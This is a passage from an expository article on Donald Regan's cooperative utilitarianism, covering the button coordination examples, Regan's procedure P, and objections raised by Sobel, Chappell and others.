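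Suppose again that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. The procedure correctly prescribes not pushing for each of them, given that the other does not push. Both may have followed the procedure without mistake, and they still get 6.

A procedure that always led both of them to push would do more than identify what act utilitarianism requires, because not pushing is also right by act-utilitarian standards when neither pushes. Regan extended the argument to every exclusively act-oriented theory. For any such theory, there must be some case in which people satisfy it without doing the most good they can together, and they might have chosen those acts by a perfect method for applying the theory.

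A more ingenious proposal is a theory that requires Whiff to push if Poof is using a perfect method for applying that same theory. Regan objected that this is circular. We need to know what the theory requires before we can say which methods are perfect, but what it requires depends on which methods are perfect. We could break the circle by describing the method without mentioning the theory. Regan accepted that this might work, but he thought that developing the idea could well lead to cooperative utilitarianism. We would also no longer be taking an act-oriented theory and adding a method for applying it.

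### Contrived theories that escape the proof

Theories can be contrived to escape the proof. In one of Regan's examples, Whiff must push if Poof pushes. If Poof does not push, Whiff must refrain while thinking of a larger number than any Poof thinks of while refraining. The same rules apply to Poof, with the roles reversed.

Anyone who satisfies this theory makes the same choice about pushing as the other agent, and therefore does the best thing available. But if neither pushes, they cannot both satisfy it, because they cannot each think of a larger number than the other. They can both satisfy it only if both push, so the theory is adaptable in this case. Regan said one could construct similar theories that are adaptable in every case. Another version replaces the mental requirement with a physical one, in which each agent who refrains must move a finger farther from the button than the other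 does.

Regan's condition excludes these theories, because Whiff can refrain when Poof refrains and still fail to satisfy them. Regan counted this in the condition's favour, since nobody would class such theories with the traditional ones. A utilitarian also has no reason to require people to think of large numbers or move their fingers farther away, because neither changes the amount of good produced.

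The finger example shows how narrowly we have to understand "act" in the proof. Moving a finger farther away is an act in the ordinary sense, but Regan proved only that a theory cannot have both guarantees if it chooses solely among acts described by the features that affect the outcome. A successful theory has to add a requirement that the agents cannot all meet while settling for the worse result. Regan wanted to find a requirement that a utilitarian would have some reason to accept.

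### Requiring more than acts

A theory that requires something besides acts can still fail to meet both demands. The version of rule utilitarianism that requires people to try to satisfy the best rules is not adaptable either, because a person who sincerely tries may still do something terrible. But a theory can require a method of deciding without becoming subjective, because it can require Whiff to apply the method correctly, whatever Whiff believed beforehand. Regan suggested that Kant's principle of acting on a maxim that everyone could follow might be a theory of this kind, if acting on a maxim involves having it in mind.

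Sobel argued that, on a different reading of the universal guarantee, no theory of any kind can have both guarantees. He distinguished everyone satisfying a theory from everyone doing what would satisfy it in the actual circumstances, including what other people will do. If neither Charlotte nor Emily crosses the lawn, each could do better by crossing alone, so any theory with the individual guarantee must require each to cross in those circumstances. But if both did so, the result would be worse than if neither had. This does not undermine Regan's theory, because he asked what happens when everyone actually satisfies the theory, and once both women cross, neither satisfies act utilitarianism. Sobel accepted that cooperative utilitarianism combines the two guarantees on the reading that Regan needs.

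Regan thought a moral theory could require more than acts, and he told readers who disagreed that they would have to give up one of the guarantees. In *Maximalism and Rational Control*, Portmore (2015) offers a reason to share Regan's view. He argues that our options include whatever we can control by responding to reasons, which covers beliefs and intentions as well as voluntary acts.

One of his examples, adapted from Johan Gustafsson, is a game with two boxes. A player who agrees to take part can see $1,000 in one box but not what is in the other. The player later learns that the other box contains $1 if he or she intended from the start to take both boxes, and $1,000,001 otherwise. Two players might each agree to take part and then take both boxes. The one who intended to do so from the start gets $1,001, while the one who waited for the information gets $1,001,001. A theory that could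 require only voluntary acts could not require people to do what the richer player did.

The example only partly supports Regan. In the game, the intention itself changes how much money is in the box, so an act utilitarian could judge the intention by its consequences too, but in the button case the values depend only on who pushes. Portmore's view of control helps Regan answer the complaint that nobody can be required to have particular attitudes, but it does not explain why these attitudes should matter when they leave the value of each outcome unchanged.

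### Whether every earlier theory was act-oriented

Sobel objected that Regan had not shown that every earlier utilitarian theory was exclusively act-oriented, because he relied on an intuitive notion and one clear case. Regan's argument therefore did not establish that cooperative utilitarianism succeeds where all its predecessors failed. Sobel credits this point to Raymond Frey's 1983 review of the book. Frey's example was the theory in R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people rely on general principles they have learned. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Since the theory is partly about how people should think, it is not obvious that someone can satisfy it just by doing the right act.

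Sobel acknowledged that Hare's book is an awkward example of an earlier theory, since it appeared a year after Regan's. He also suggested a remedy, listing the presumably few earlier theories that are not clearly act-oriented and checking each one separately. He began with Hare's, which he said provides neither guarantee and is not meant to provide either.

The objection does not affect the proof, which applies to any theory that meets Regan's condition. Regan also said that by "traditional" he meant any exclusively act-oriented utilitarian theory, including ones nobody had yet proposed, so his claim about traditional theories holds. His claim to have done something no earlier utilitarian had done is historical and depends on the kind of survey Sobel described. Harrod's second refinement, which Regan named as a forerunner, would be a more serious test of that claim than Hare's theory. If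 it escaped the proof, Regan's claim to originality would be weaker, but this would give no reason to return to theories about acts alone.

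## How cooperative utilitarianism works, step by step

Cooperative utilitarianism requires each agent to cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, in producing the best consequences possible given what the non-cooperators do. An agent cannot satisfy it just by pushing or not pushing a button, because cooperating also requires having a certain aim and certain beliefs. The theory is therefore not exclusively act-oriented, so the impossibility proof does not apply to it. It is still an objective theory.

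### What counts as cooperating

Regan works out what cooperation is by looking at how it can fail. He keeps the values of the button case and adds the assumption that not pushing serves each agent's own interests, whatever the other does. If Poof is selfish and knows this, Poof does not push, and nothing Whiff does can count as cooperating with Poof. The best Whiff can do is not push either, which gives an outcome worth 6.

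But cooperation can also fail when both of them push and get 10. This happens in each of the following cases:

- Poof is selfish but misinformed, and pushes in the belief that pushing serves Poof's own interests. Whiff is unselfish, sees what Poof will do, and pushes too.
- Poof wants the best result but thinks that it comes about when Poof pushes and Whiff does not. Whiff knows what Poof will do and pushes as well. If Poof knew this, Poof would take the effort to be wasted.
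- Poof wants the best result and understands the values, but believes that Whiff is selfish and wrongly thinks that pushing pays. Poof therefore expects Whiff to push, and pushes. Whiff works this out and pushes too.

In all of these cases, Whiff's motives and beliefs are faultless, yet Whiff is not cooperating with Poof, because Poof is not cooperating with anyone. Poof has a different aim, misunderstands the case, or is wrong about Whiff. Regan points out that saying two selfish and misinformed agents who both pushed had cooperated "in spite of themselves" would be a way of admitting that they had not really cooperated.

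Mistakes are possible at higher levels too. Poof might know that Whiff means well and understands the case, but wrongly think that Whiff takes Poof to be selfish. Regan suggests that each person must share the aim, understand the case, and know that the others do too. Beyond that, it is enough that nobody has a false belief about what the others believe. This avoids requiring an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, which perfect cooperation would seem to need but nobody could hold. Each person must also do the right act, since a well-meaning and fully informed Poof might still fail to push because of a seizure or a slip of the finger.

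The three cases above suggest that people can all do their parts in the best pattern of behaviour without cooperating. We also cannot tell from people's acts alone who is responsible when cooperation breaks down. If Poof selfishly does not push and Whiff responds by not pushing, they have done the same thing, but only Poof is at fault.

Cooperating also differs from keeping an agreement. Whiff and Poof can cooperate without having talked, if each is confident of the other's goodwill and understanding. Even when they have an agreement, each may have reason to keep it only because the other is expected to keep it, so Regan thinks that using an agreement often depends on cooperation in his sense. He concedes that his definition may be too narrow, since in ordinary speech two people who resist the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma might count as cooperating even though they have different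 aims. But he prefers the word "cooperation" to "coordination" because "coordination" suggests to him that only the final acts matter.

Regan's analysis resembles David Lewis's account of conventions, and both draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people with a common aim match their choices. Lewis and Schelling, however, assumed that everyone involved wants to coordinate and understands the problem. A moral agent cannot assume this and has to find out which of the people involved are trying to solve the same problem.

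### The five steps

It may seem odd to tell one person to cooperate. If Poof is unwilling, Whiff cannot cooperate with Poof, and a moral theory should not require the impossible. Regan avoids this by requiring each person to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. In outline, each agent should:

1. Be ready to do his or her part in the best plan for the group of cooperators, whoever they turn out to be.
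2. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to cooperate. These agents must understand the situation and must themselves correctly identify the others who are willing and well informed.
3. Find out how everyone else behaves, or how they would respond to what the cooperators might do.
4. Find the best pattern of behaviour for the cooperators, given how everyone else behaves.
5. Do his or her part in that pattern.

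The first step answers the simplest form of Harrison's charge of circularity against Harrod, because Whiff can be ready to cooperate without first knowing whether Poof is. Only what Whiff does next depends on Poof.

If Whiff correctly finds that nobody else is available, the group consists of Whiff alone, and its best pattern of behaviour is Whiff's best act given what everyone else does. Whiff therefore does what act utilitarianism requires. Regan calls this cooperating with the empty class, though he does not insist on the phrase. He compares Whiff to a lone volunteer in an example from Colin Strang, who can only stand ready at a lifeboat that takes two people to launch.

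### An example with three people

The differences between the theories are easier to see with three people. Suppose that A and B each choose X, Y or Z, while C either joins them or refuses. None of them can influence the others. The table gives the value of each outcome.

| | C joins | C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B both choose X** | 12 | −2 |
| **A and B both choose Y** | 11 | 10 |
| **A and B both choose Z** | 7 | 6 |
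| **A and B choose differently** | 1 | 0 |

If all three satisfy cooperative utilitarianism, they get 12. If all three satisfy act utilitarianism, they may get 12, 11 or 7. Once C has joined and A and B have made the same choice, any one of them would lower the total by switching alone.

Now suppose C selfishly refuses. The best-pattern rule still requires A and B to choose X, because that would be best if C joined, so they get −2. They satisfy act utilitarianism if both choose Y, which yields 10, but also if both choose Z, which yields 6, because neither could improve on 6 alone. Cooperative utilitarianism requires A and B to identify each other as cooperators, treat C's refusal as given, and do the best they can together, so they both choose Y and get 10. As in the earlier example of the neighbour with a separate button, the individual and universal guarantees would not be enough to rule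 out the outcome worth 6.

What A and B should do depends on how the others behave. If C joins for some selfish reason, C is still not a cooperator, but A and B can take C's joining as given and both choose X, which yields 12. If C could see what they did and would join only if both chose Y, they should both choose Y, which yields 11. If C refuses and B thoughtlessly chooses Z, A is the only cooperator left and should also choose Z, as act utilitarianism would require too.

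### The argument for adaptability and its weak point

Regan argues that his theory is adaptable by following the people who satisfy it through the five steps. They are all ready to do their parts, and they identify one another as the cooperators. They are right about how everyone else behaves, so they all find the same best pattern for their group. They then do their parts in it, and so produce the most good they can together, given what everyone else does.

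The weak point is the claim that cooperators identify one another. If A wrongly counts C as a cooperator, A will choose X as part of a plan that C will not follow. Leaving out a fellow cooperator is just as bad. Suppose Whiff and Poof could both satisfy the theory while each regarded the other as a non-cooperator. Neither would push, each would be doing the best thing given what the other did, and they would get 6, just as they can under act utilitarianism. A larger group could split into factions in the same way.

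Correct identification is hard to explain without arguing in a circle. For A to count B as a cooperator, B must correctly identify the cooperators, who may include A. So whether B qualifies seems to depend on whether A does, and vice versa. If A tries to check what B believes about A's beliefs about B, and so on, A may never finish. B must also be right about how the non-cooperators behave, but A seems to need to know who they are before checking this.

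Cooperators must also act correctly in the end, which raises a further problem. If A has to know in advance whether B will choose X, Y or Z, A already knows enough to apply act utilitarianism, and the new theory seems to have no advantage. Regan replies that A only needs to know that B will act on whatever plan B finally reaches. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* makes a related comparison. If two people in the button case know only that the other satisfies cooperative utilitarianism, they are certain to get the best result. If they know only that the other satisfies act utilitarianism, each might just as well expect the other not to push.

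### Procedures that fail

Regan constructs an explicit procedure for deciding what to do in order to show that a theory can avoid the circle and the regress. He does not intend it as a practical guide. The right act is the one an agent reaches by following the procedure correctly, so the procedure is not a way to find acts that are right by some independent standard.

In this procedure, finding something out means only forming a correct belief about it. Whiff's belief about Poof may be based on past experience, direct observation or nothing, and Whiff may form it before Poof has decided anything. So the procedure does not assume that either influences the other.

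Regan's first attempt, which he labels a false start, is close to the five steps. Whiff is willing to do whatever the last step requires, and lists the other agents who are equally willing and are attempting the same procedure. Whiff then finds out how everyone else behaves, works out the best pattern for Whiff and the people on the list, and acts on it. This succeeds if Whiff and Poof both follow it correctly, and also if Poof refuses to take part. But suppose that Poof starts out willing and then mistakenly concludes that the best pattern is for Whiff to push and Poof not to. Whiff has listed Poof as willing, and so pushes alone. The result is 0, although Whiff followed the procedure perfectly and could have produced 6 by not pushing.

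In the second attempt, Whiff checks whether anyone on the list has made a mistake so far. If someone has, Whiff removes that person and works out a new plan for the smaller group. But Poof can make a mistake during this check. Suppose both get everything right until then. Whiff correctly finds no mistakes and pushes. Poof wrongly decides that Whiff has made one, removes Whiff from the list, and does not push, expecting that Whiff won't either, so they get 0 again.

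The third attempt adds another check to catch mistakes made during the previous check. Poof can then make a mistake during the new check, just as Whiff finishes and pushes. Each check would need another after it, and nobody can complete an infinite series of checks.

Regan also considers a single check that covers itself. Whiff would have to determine whether Poof had made a mistake at any earlier step or was making one at this step. But whether Poof is making a mistake at this step depends on whether Whiff is, so we could not work out what Whiff ought to decide without already knowing the answer.

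### The procedure that works

Regan calls his successful procedure P. In the version below, the candidates are the other agents whom a follower of P still regards as possible cooperators, and the group is the candidates plus the follower.

0. Count every other agent as a candidate.
1. Remove any candidate who goes wrong in one of these formal ways:
   - after step 4, the candidate does not go on to step 5;
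   - after step 5, the candidate does not go to step 2 or step 6, whichever fits what the candidate believes at step 5;
   - after step 6, the candidate does not go to step 2 or step 7, whichever fits what the candidate believes at step 6;
   - on reaching step 7, the candidate attempts some other step, or does not act on the plan that he or she last found at step 4.
2. Take the remaining candidates and yourself as the group, and everyone else as outsiders.
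3. Find out how the outsiders behave.
4. Find the best plan for the group, given how the outsiders behave.
5. Find out whether any candidate makes a mistake at an earlier step or fails to attempt one. If so, remove every candidate who does, and go back to step 2. If not, go on to step 6.
6. Find out whether any candidate goes through step 2 again. If so, remove every candidate who does not, and go back to step 2. If not, go on to step 7.
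7. Do your part in the current plan.

"Earlier" and "again" refer to the order of steps in each person's reasoning, not to when the steps happen, so Whiff may finish reasoning before Poof begins. From Whiff's point of view, Poof goes through step 2 "again" if Poof goes through it more times in total than Whiff has so far.

In the three-person example, suppose that A and B follow P correctly while C selfishly refuses without attempting P. A and B don't remove C at step 1, because the formal mistakes listed there concern only how people move on from steps they have reached. They therefore start with the plan worth 12, in which C joins. At step 5, they find that C has not attempted the earlier steps, so they remove C and go back to step 2. With C now an outsider who refuses, the best plan for A and B is to choose Y. This time neither finds a mistake at step 5. If neither goes through step 2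 again, both move on to step 7, choose Y and get 10.

P also handles the mistake that defeated the second attempt. Suppose Poof wrongly decides at step 5 that Whiff has made a mistake, and goes back to step 2. Whiff finds at step 6 that Poof is going back, so Whiff goes back too. When Whiff next reaches step 5, Poof's wrong judgment counts as an earlier mistake, so Whiff removes Poof and finds out what Poof is going to do. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff does not push either, and they get 6.

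None of the checks is circular. At step 1, Whiff looks ahead to the rest of Poof's reasoning, but asks only whether Poof's moves fit Poof's own beliefs, not whether those beliefs are correct. At step 5, Whiff asks only whether Poof has been correct in earlier steps. At step 6, Whiff looks ahead to how many times Poof goes through step 2, but does not ask how many times Poof ought to.

Regan found one real difficulty and fixed it with a small change. At step 5, Whiff has to check whether Poof was right to keep or remove Whiff at step 1, but this depends partly on steps Whiff has not yet taken. Regan therefore has Whiff assume that Poof made a mistake if Poof removed Whiff at step 1. If Whiff goes on to finish without a formal mistake, the assumption is true. Otherwise, Whiff has failed to satisfy P anyway, so another mistake makes no difference.

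### Why P ends and who is left in the group

People who satisfy P never remove one another, because they remove only agents who make some mistake. At each stage they all remove the same agents, so they always have the same group and the same plan in mind, and whenever one of them goes back to step 2, they all do.

They cannot go on doing this forever. Each return from step 5 removes at least one candidate, and the number of agents is finite. A return from step 6 may not remove anyone, but it happens only when some other candidate is also repeating the steps, and no agent can go through infinitely many steps. Regan denies that this is an improper appeal to practical limits, since he had ruled out an endless series of checks for the same reason. He estimates that P never requires anyone to continue for more than about ten steps after everyone else has stopped.

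P does not specify when the group should stop. If Whiff and Poof have made no mistakes and removed everyone else, they could correctly both stop or both go round again. If only Poof goes round again, both have made a mistake, because each should stop if and only if the other does. Satisfying P therefore requires them to stop together, but P includes no method for doing so. Regan admits this and compares it to the indeterminacy of act utilitarianism. But it does not affect the value achieved here, because any two ways of satisfying P in the same situation differ only in how many rounds the followers go through.

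When they stop, the group consists of exactly the people who satisfy P. It includes all of them, because they never remove one another. To see that it includes nobody else, suppose Jones is still in the group at the end. The last check at step 5 established that Jones had made no mistake up to the final plan. Jones then moved on through steps 5 and 6, as the followers of P did. Because step 1 removed anyone whose moves did not fit their beliefs, Jones must have believed, correctly, that nobody had made a mistake and that nobody was going round again. Step 1 also removed anyone who would not act on their final plan. Jones has therefore made no mistakes at all, and so satisfies P.

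Everyone in this group acts on the best plan for the group, given what the outsiders do, so P is adaptable. Whiff and Poof can still both mean well and get only 6 if each wrongly thinks the other is unwilling and neither pushes. Act utilitarianism counts both as having done what they ought, but under P both have made a mistake, which is how Regan's theory excludes the worse result. This guarantee covers people who form the right beliefs about each other, and P does not tell them how to form those beliefs.

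Regan regards P as one detailed model of cooperative utilitarianism and says that other procedures built along the same lines would have served as well. In all of them, each agent starts by treating everyone as a potential cooperator and gradually excludes those who turn out not to be available. The list of five steps is therefore misleadingly linear, since agents may have to revise both the group of cooperators and the plan several times.

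### One person at different times

The discussion of agreements showed that a person can face the button problem with their later self. Regan therefore addresses P to each moment of a person's life separately, not to the person as a whole. Otherwise he would have had to ask whether someone could follow P correctly and still fail to coordinate their actions on different days.

On this approach, Whiff on Tuesday and Whiff on Wednesday are separate agents, and each has to identify the other as a cooperator, just as each has to identify Poof. If Whiff satisfies P at every moment, these agents coordinate with one another and with anyone else who satisfies P at every moment. If Whiff is going to be selfish on Wednesday, Whiff on Tuesday has to plan around that as if it were someone else's selfishness. Regan acknowledges that people usually find it easier to coordinate with themselves than with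 others, but P does not rely on this.

### Several equally good plans

P as stated assumes that the group always has a single best plan. Suppose instead that Whiff and Poof produce 10 if both push, 10 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one does. Even if they understand the case perfectly and trust each other completely, they may still not know what to do.

Regan sketches a modified version of P for such cases. At step 4, each follower finds all the best plans. After checking for mistakes, each tentatively selects one of these plans and finds out whether everyone else in the group has selected the same one. If not, they go back to step 2 without removing anybody. If they select plans at random, the chance that they still disagree approaches zero as they repeat the process. With two people and two plans, it halves with each attempt, so after ten attempts it is below one in a thousand.

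Real people usually cannot find out what others have tentatively chosen, so Regan also suggests some practical techniques. One, which he takes from Schelling, is to look for a cue that makes one plan stand out. If two people will win a prize for both writing the same word, "heads" or "tails", most pairs will write "heads". Asked to pick the same baseball player from Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax, people who know the game will pick Koufax, because he was a pitcher and the other two were hitters. They need not have preferred him beforehand. Precedent is another common cue, and it can also help people who need to do different things. If one pushed last time and the other did not, each can repeat what he or she did.

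When no cue picks out one of the best plans, it may be better to aim for a slightly worse plan that does stand out. Suppose two people each have the same three options. They produce 2 if both take the first, 3 if both take the second or both take the third, and 0 if they choose differently. If both aim for 3, they have an even chance of choosing the same option, for an average of 1.5. Only one plan produces 2, so if both aim for 2, they are sure to get it.

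A third technique is to randomize. Regan has a second button example, the one-pusher case, in which the result is best when exactly one of the two agents pushes.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

If Whiff and Poof have no cue to tell them which of them should push, and each decides by tossing a coin, their expected value is 2.75. They would do better if both pushed, which would give them 3. If each independently pushes with probability *p*, the expected value is 3*p*² + 8*p*(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5*p*², which reaches its maximum of 3.2 when *p* is 4/5.

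Smart had recommended this kind of randomizing as an act-utilitarian solution. Regan replied that act utilitarianism permits it here but does not require it. If Poof pushes with probability 4/5, Whiff can expect 3.2 from pushing (4/5 of 3 plus 1/5 of 4) and also 3.2 from not pushing (4/5 of 4), so Whiff satisfies act utilitarianism whatever he does. If Poof does anything else, act utilitarianism does not permit Whiff to randomize in these proportions. Regan thought that Smart was really recommending cooperative utilitarianism without recognizing it.

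These techniques do not always lead people to satisfy cooperative utilitarianism. For example, someone might aim for a worse plan because it stands out. Regan offers the techniques as the best that willing cooperators can do when they cannot settle on one of the best plans.

He applies them to a lawn that people have 1,000 occasions to cross in a year, when the best number of crossings is 100. People could use cues, such as leaving the crossings to barefoot children, who do less damage than adults in cleated shoes. They could also cross with a probability of 1/10 on each occasion. If the 1,000 occasions belong to 100 people with ten occasions each, an even simpler solution is for each person to cross exactly once. This gives exactly 100 crossings, which randomizing would not guarantee.

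All of this assumes that everyone is a cooperator. Suppose instead that the occasions belong to 1,000 different people, that 500 of them are selfish and will cross whatever happens, and that 500 crossings are enough to do all the possible damage. The remaining 500 then have only one best plan, which is to cross as well, whereas the whole population had many equally good plans. Utilitarian generalization treats all 1,000 people as being in the same position, and in its usual form it would require the remaining 500 to walk around a lawn that the others will ruin anyway.

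## Objections to Regan's theory and his replies

Regan's guarantee covers the results of Whiff and Poof pushing or not pushing their buttons, but not the results of how they decide. This limit hides a defect in his theory that he admits he cannot fix.

### The mad telepath

Regan imagines a mad telepath who monitors Whiff's reasoning and will plant a bomb in Macy's department store if Whiff applies cooperative utilitarianism. The bomb would do more harm than any good Whiff and Poof could achieve with the buttons. The problem can also arise in ordinary cases, because the best plan may be so little better than the alternatives that working it out is not worth the effort. In either case, Whiff can satisfy the theory perfectly and leave the world worse off than if Whiff had ignored it.

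Requiring agents only to do what the procedure would have picked, whether or not they go through it, would not repair the theory. Suppose that both agents are selfish and neither pushes. If Whiff had followed the procedure, Whiff would have found Poof unwilling and would not have pushed. Whiff has therefore done what the repaired theory requires, and by the same reasoning so has Poof, yet they get 6. The repaired theory requires only acts, so the impossibility proof applies to it.

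Regan also considers moving the decision up a level. Before deciding about the button, Whiff can choose a method for making that decision, such as cooperative utilitarianism, act utilitarianism or a coin toss. If Whiff uses cooperative utilitarianism to choose the method, the bomb counts among the consequences, and Whiff will choose some other method for the button. But the telepath may object to Whiff's using the theory even to choose a method, and the same can happen at every higher level. Adaptability is still worth having at these levels because they can also contain coordination problems. For example, the telepath might be offended only if Whiff and Poof use different methods. But whichever level Whiff starts at, the guarantee doesn't cover the effects of using the theory there.

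Regan argues that every theory must have either this defect or the one he found in act utilitarianism. A theory that requires only acts cannot be adaptable. If a theory requires anything else, a telepath could punish people for doing it. Adding an exception that drops the extra requirement whenever a telepath would punish it does not solve the problem. If the telepath threatened both agents, the theory would require only acts of them, and they could again satisfy it while getting 6.

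Regan acknowledges that the comparison between the two defects is less conclusive. He thinks his theory's defect is less serious because mad telepaths are rare, and because little is at stake when coordination is not worth the effort. He adds that act utilitarianism has almost no advantage here in practice. In theory, people can satisfy it without having any particular thoughts, but real act utilitarians rely on rules of thumb, and a telepath could bomb Macy's in response to those too. He does not claim that common sense would tell Whiff how to deal with the telepath, because he had refused to let act utilitarians appeal to what is obvious.

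Regan's estimate of the effort involved is more doubtful. For the theory itself, he counts only the time needed to hold the required beliefs, not the time needed to discover which beliefs are correct. In practice, he expects people to use a shortcut that takes very little effort. But the shortcut does not come with the guarantee, so people who use it may lose the benefit.

In response to Richard Chappell's defence of Regan's theory in the 2010 blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a reader imagined a button that works too briefly for Whiff and Poof to identify each other. Cooperative utilitarians would always miss their chance, while act utilitarians might push in time. Chappell agreed that this was a real worry. He pointed out that the theory requires only a true belief about the other person, which need not take a long inquiry, but he accepted that the button might disappear before anyone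 could form even that. He also argued that act utilitarianism lets people choose the worse of two options they have, whereas following Regan's theory here removes one of the options, which he thought might be less of a theoretical flaw. Someone who cares only about results has little reason to agree, since the loss is the same.

### Faulting people who produce the best result

If Whiff and Poof both push because each wrongly thinks he will gain by pushing, they produce a result with a value of 10, but neither satisfies cooperative utilitarianism. It seems odd to fault them under a theory based on consequences when no better result was possible.

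Regan argues for looking at agents' attitudes because their behaviour alone does not show who is available to cooperate. Harsanyi had proposed that rule utilitarians should choose the best behaviour for themselves and any other "flexible" agents, taking the behaviour of "rigid" agents as given. He suggested that rigid agents are those whose behaviour others can predict with reasonable certainty. If Whiff and Poof each know that the other will not push, each classes the other as rigid and sees himself as the only flexible agent. His best choice is then not to push. Both have followed Harsanyi's proposal, and they get 6. Regan thought that Harsanyi might have arrived at something like cooperative utilitarianism if he had developed the idea further.

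So Regan requires these attitudes because they allow people of goodwill to find one another, not because they are good in themselves. If anyone objects that we cannot choose what to believe, he is willing to ask only that people formulate the right propositions and act on them, whether or not they feel any special conviction.

A critic might still compare Regan's theory to a contrived one that lets Whiff refrain only while thinking of a larger number than Poof is. Regan replies that any number of people can follow his procedure together. He adds that it applies to everyone all the time, not just when somebody else misbehaves, and that it leads people to the right acts, whereas the contrived theory only disqualifies either Whiff or Poof when both refrain.

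This answers the charge that the requirement is arbitrary, but the theory still implies that the two selfish people who pushed failed to do what they ought. Regan observes that people who fall short of his theory do not always lose its benefits. He also says it would do no harm if cooperators counted someone who merely ended up playing the right part as one of them. His criticism of the selfish pair who push therefore seems to be a by-product of the requirement that lets him criticize a selfish pair who do not push. A utilitarian can accept this, but it is a drawback that act utilitarianism does not have.

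### Knowing other people's minds

Whiff needs to know what Poof will do in order to apply act utilitarianism, whereas applying cooperative utilitarianism requires knowing about Poof's motives, understanding of the case and beliefs about Whiff. Regan claims that his theory requires less information, or at least quite different information, because Whiff never has to ask directly whether a fellow cooperator will push.

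Regan's theory seems to require different information from a direct prediction of Poof's choice, rather than less. Whiff must also be right about whether Poof's reasoning contains any mistakes, and anyone who knows that and the values in the table can work out that Poof will push. The advantage is that Whiff may be able to learn these things when a direct prediction is impossible. If Poof's choice depends on what Poof expects of Whiff, Whiff cannot easily predict it without first settling what Whiff will do. But Whiff may know from long experience that Poof is willing to cooperate and understands such cases. If Whiff already knows what Poof will do, Regan's theory does not change which act Whiff should choose.

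These beliefs about beliefs resemble the ones Regan criticized Narveson for assuming in the story of the armed rebel. Regan replies that Narveson had to assume them at the outset, whereas cooperative utilitarianism makes holding them part of satisfying the theory. This is a fair defence of the guarantee, but it does not establish how many people will satisfy the theory. Sobel notes that people might come to hold matching true beliefs by guessing correctly, or by telling each other what they believe and intend, but Regan's theory does not ensure that they will guess correctly or trust each other.

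The theory may seem to demand the impossible if Whiff has no way to find out what Poof thinks. Regan replies that Whiff is able to hold the correct belief but unable to tell which belief is correct. Act utilitarians are in the same position when they cannot tell which act is best.

He is much less sure about a case in which Whiff's beliefs affect Poof. Suppose that Whiff acts first. If Whiff believes that Poof is willing to cooperate, this somehow makes Poof unwilling, and if Whiff believes that Poof is unwilling, this makes Poof willing. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof's willingness will be false, so Whiff cannot satisfy the theory. Regan considers two remedies:

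- The theory could exclude anyone with such a disposition from the cooperators. But this seems hard on Poof, who might turn out to be as cooperative as anyone could wish.
- The theory could require people to satisfy it only if possible. But then it would not be adaptable in these cases.

Regan leaves the problem open. He calls it troublesome but not devastating, because such cases are rare and any plausible adaptable theory would probably have the same difficulty. In a note, he raises the related question of what happens when one person's reasoning influences whether another is a cooperator, and says it is probably the most important question for the future development of his theory.

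### Putting the theory into practice

Hardly anyone could work through all of procedure P for every moral decision. Regan imagines a reader asking whether everyone really has to, and answers, "Theoretically, yes. Practically, of course not." He says people should instead go through the five steps once, as best they can. This is close to the first of the procedures he had rejected as inadequate. People who use it don't check whether the other cooperators have made mistakes, so they will often fail to satisfy the full theory.

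In simple cases, people may succeed by using a shortcut. Whiff and Poof could each assume that the other is willing to cooperate, understands the values, trusts them in return and will not deliberate any further. If these assumptions are true and both push, both have satisfied cooperative utilitarianism. Regan compares the shortcut to an act utilitarian's rules of thumb, which people should set aside when they know that the rules don't suit the case. For example, Whiff should not use the shortcut if he knows that Poof has misread the table. Regan admits that people who use the shortcut are less likely to satisfy his theory than people who use good act-utilitarian rules of thumb are to satisfy act utilitarianism. He attributes this to the features that make his theory more powerful.

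Nobody can examine thousands of minds one by one, but Regan says large groups don't require this. Each person can sort the others into classes of people in similar positions, then estimate how many in each class are willing to cooperate and how many of the rest will act in each way. For instance, a voter might estimate how many of a candidate's supporters will vote if enough others do, and how many will stay at home regardless. Regan believes he could restate the full theory in terms of such numbers without losing adaptability, though he does not give the proof.

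Regan's main example of a large group is the lawn with 1,000 opportunities to cross, where 100 crossings would be best. Real people would gain different amounts from crossing and do different amounts of damage. Regan suggests that each cooperator estimate the best number of crossings and the number of other people whose crossings would do more good than his or her own. The cooperator should cross only if the second number is smaller. If Jones thinks that 100 crossings would be best and that about sixty other people have a better reason to cross, Jones should cross. Regan does not expect these estimates to produce exactly the best result, but he thinks they would probably do better than a rule that keeps everybody off the grass.

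Randomizing may be less convenient, because a probability of one in ten is hard to produce with a coin. If people crossed only after tossing three heads in a row, which has a probability of one in eight, there would be about 125 crossings on average, and these might seriously harm the grass. Regan accepts that randomizing may not be worth the trouble here, though he thinks it would be when the proportions are simpler or more is at stake.

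Smart limited his advice to randomize to act utilitarians who could expect most of the others to reason as they did, and he described the result as a convention among act utilitarians. Regan replies that the practice of keeping promises fits that description better. Where most people keep their promises, act utilitarianism generally requires each person to do so too. But if everyone else randomizes in the best proportions, it permits the remaining person to do the same but does not require it.

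Some of Regan's practical techniques involve giving up on the best possible outcome, which may seem strange for his theory to recommend. He answers with an example in which Whiff and Poof produce 10 if they make the same choice about pushing and 0 if they do not, but Whiff also has a third option that produces 9 whatever Poof does. If Poof seems equally likely to push or not, Whiff can expect only 5 from trying to match Poof. A sensible act utilitarian would take the 9, even though one of the other two options is certain to produce 10. Any consequentialist theory needs such compromises when people must act without knowing all the facts.

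Regan's replies show that people can use his theory, at least roughly, once they have identified one another as cooperators. He says much less about how they should identify one another.

### Whether it is only act utilitarianism

An act utilitarian might accept all of this and treat "follow cooperative utilitarianism" as one more option to judge by its consequences. Suppose Whiff can push, not push or follow cooperative utilitarianism, and Poof selfishly does not push. If Whiff follows cooperative utilitarianism, Whiff will discover this and not push either. The result is 6, the same as if Whiff had simply chosen not to push, so act utilitarianism permits both options. The same is true of Poof if Whiff selfishly does not push. Both can therefore satisfy the expanded version of act utilitarianism while getting 6.

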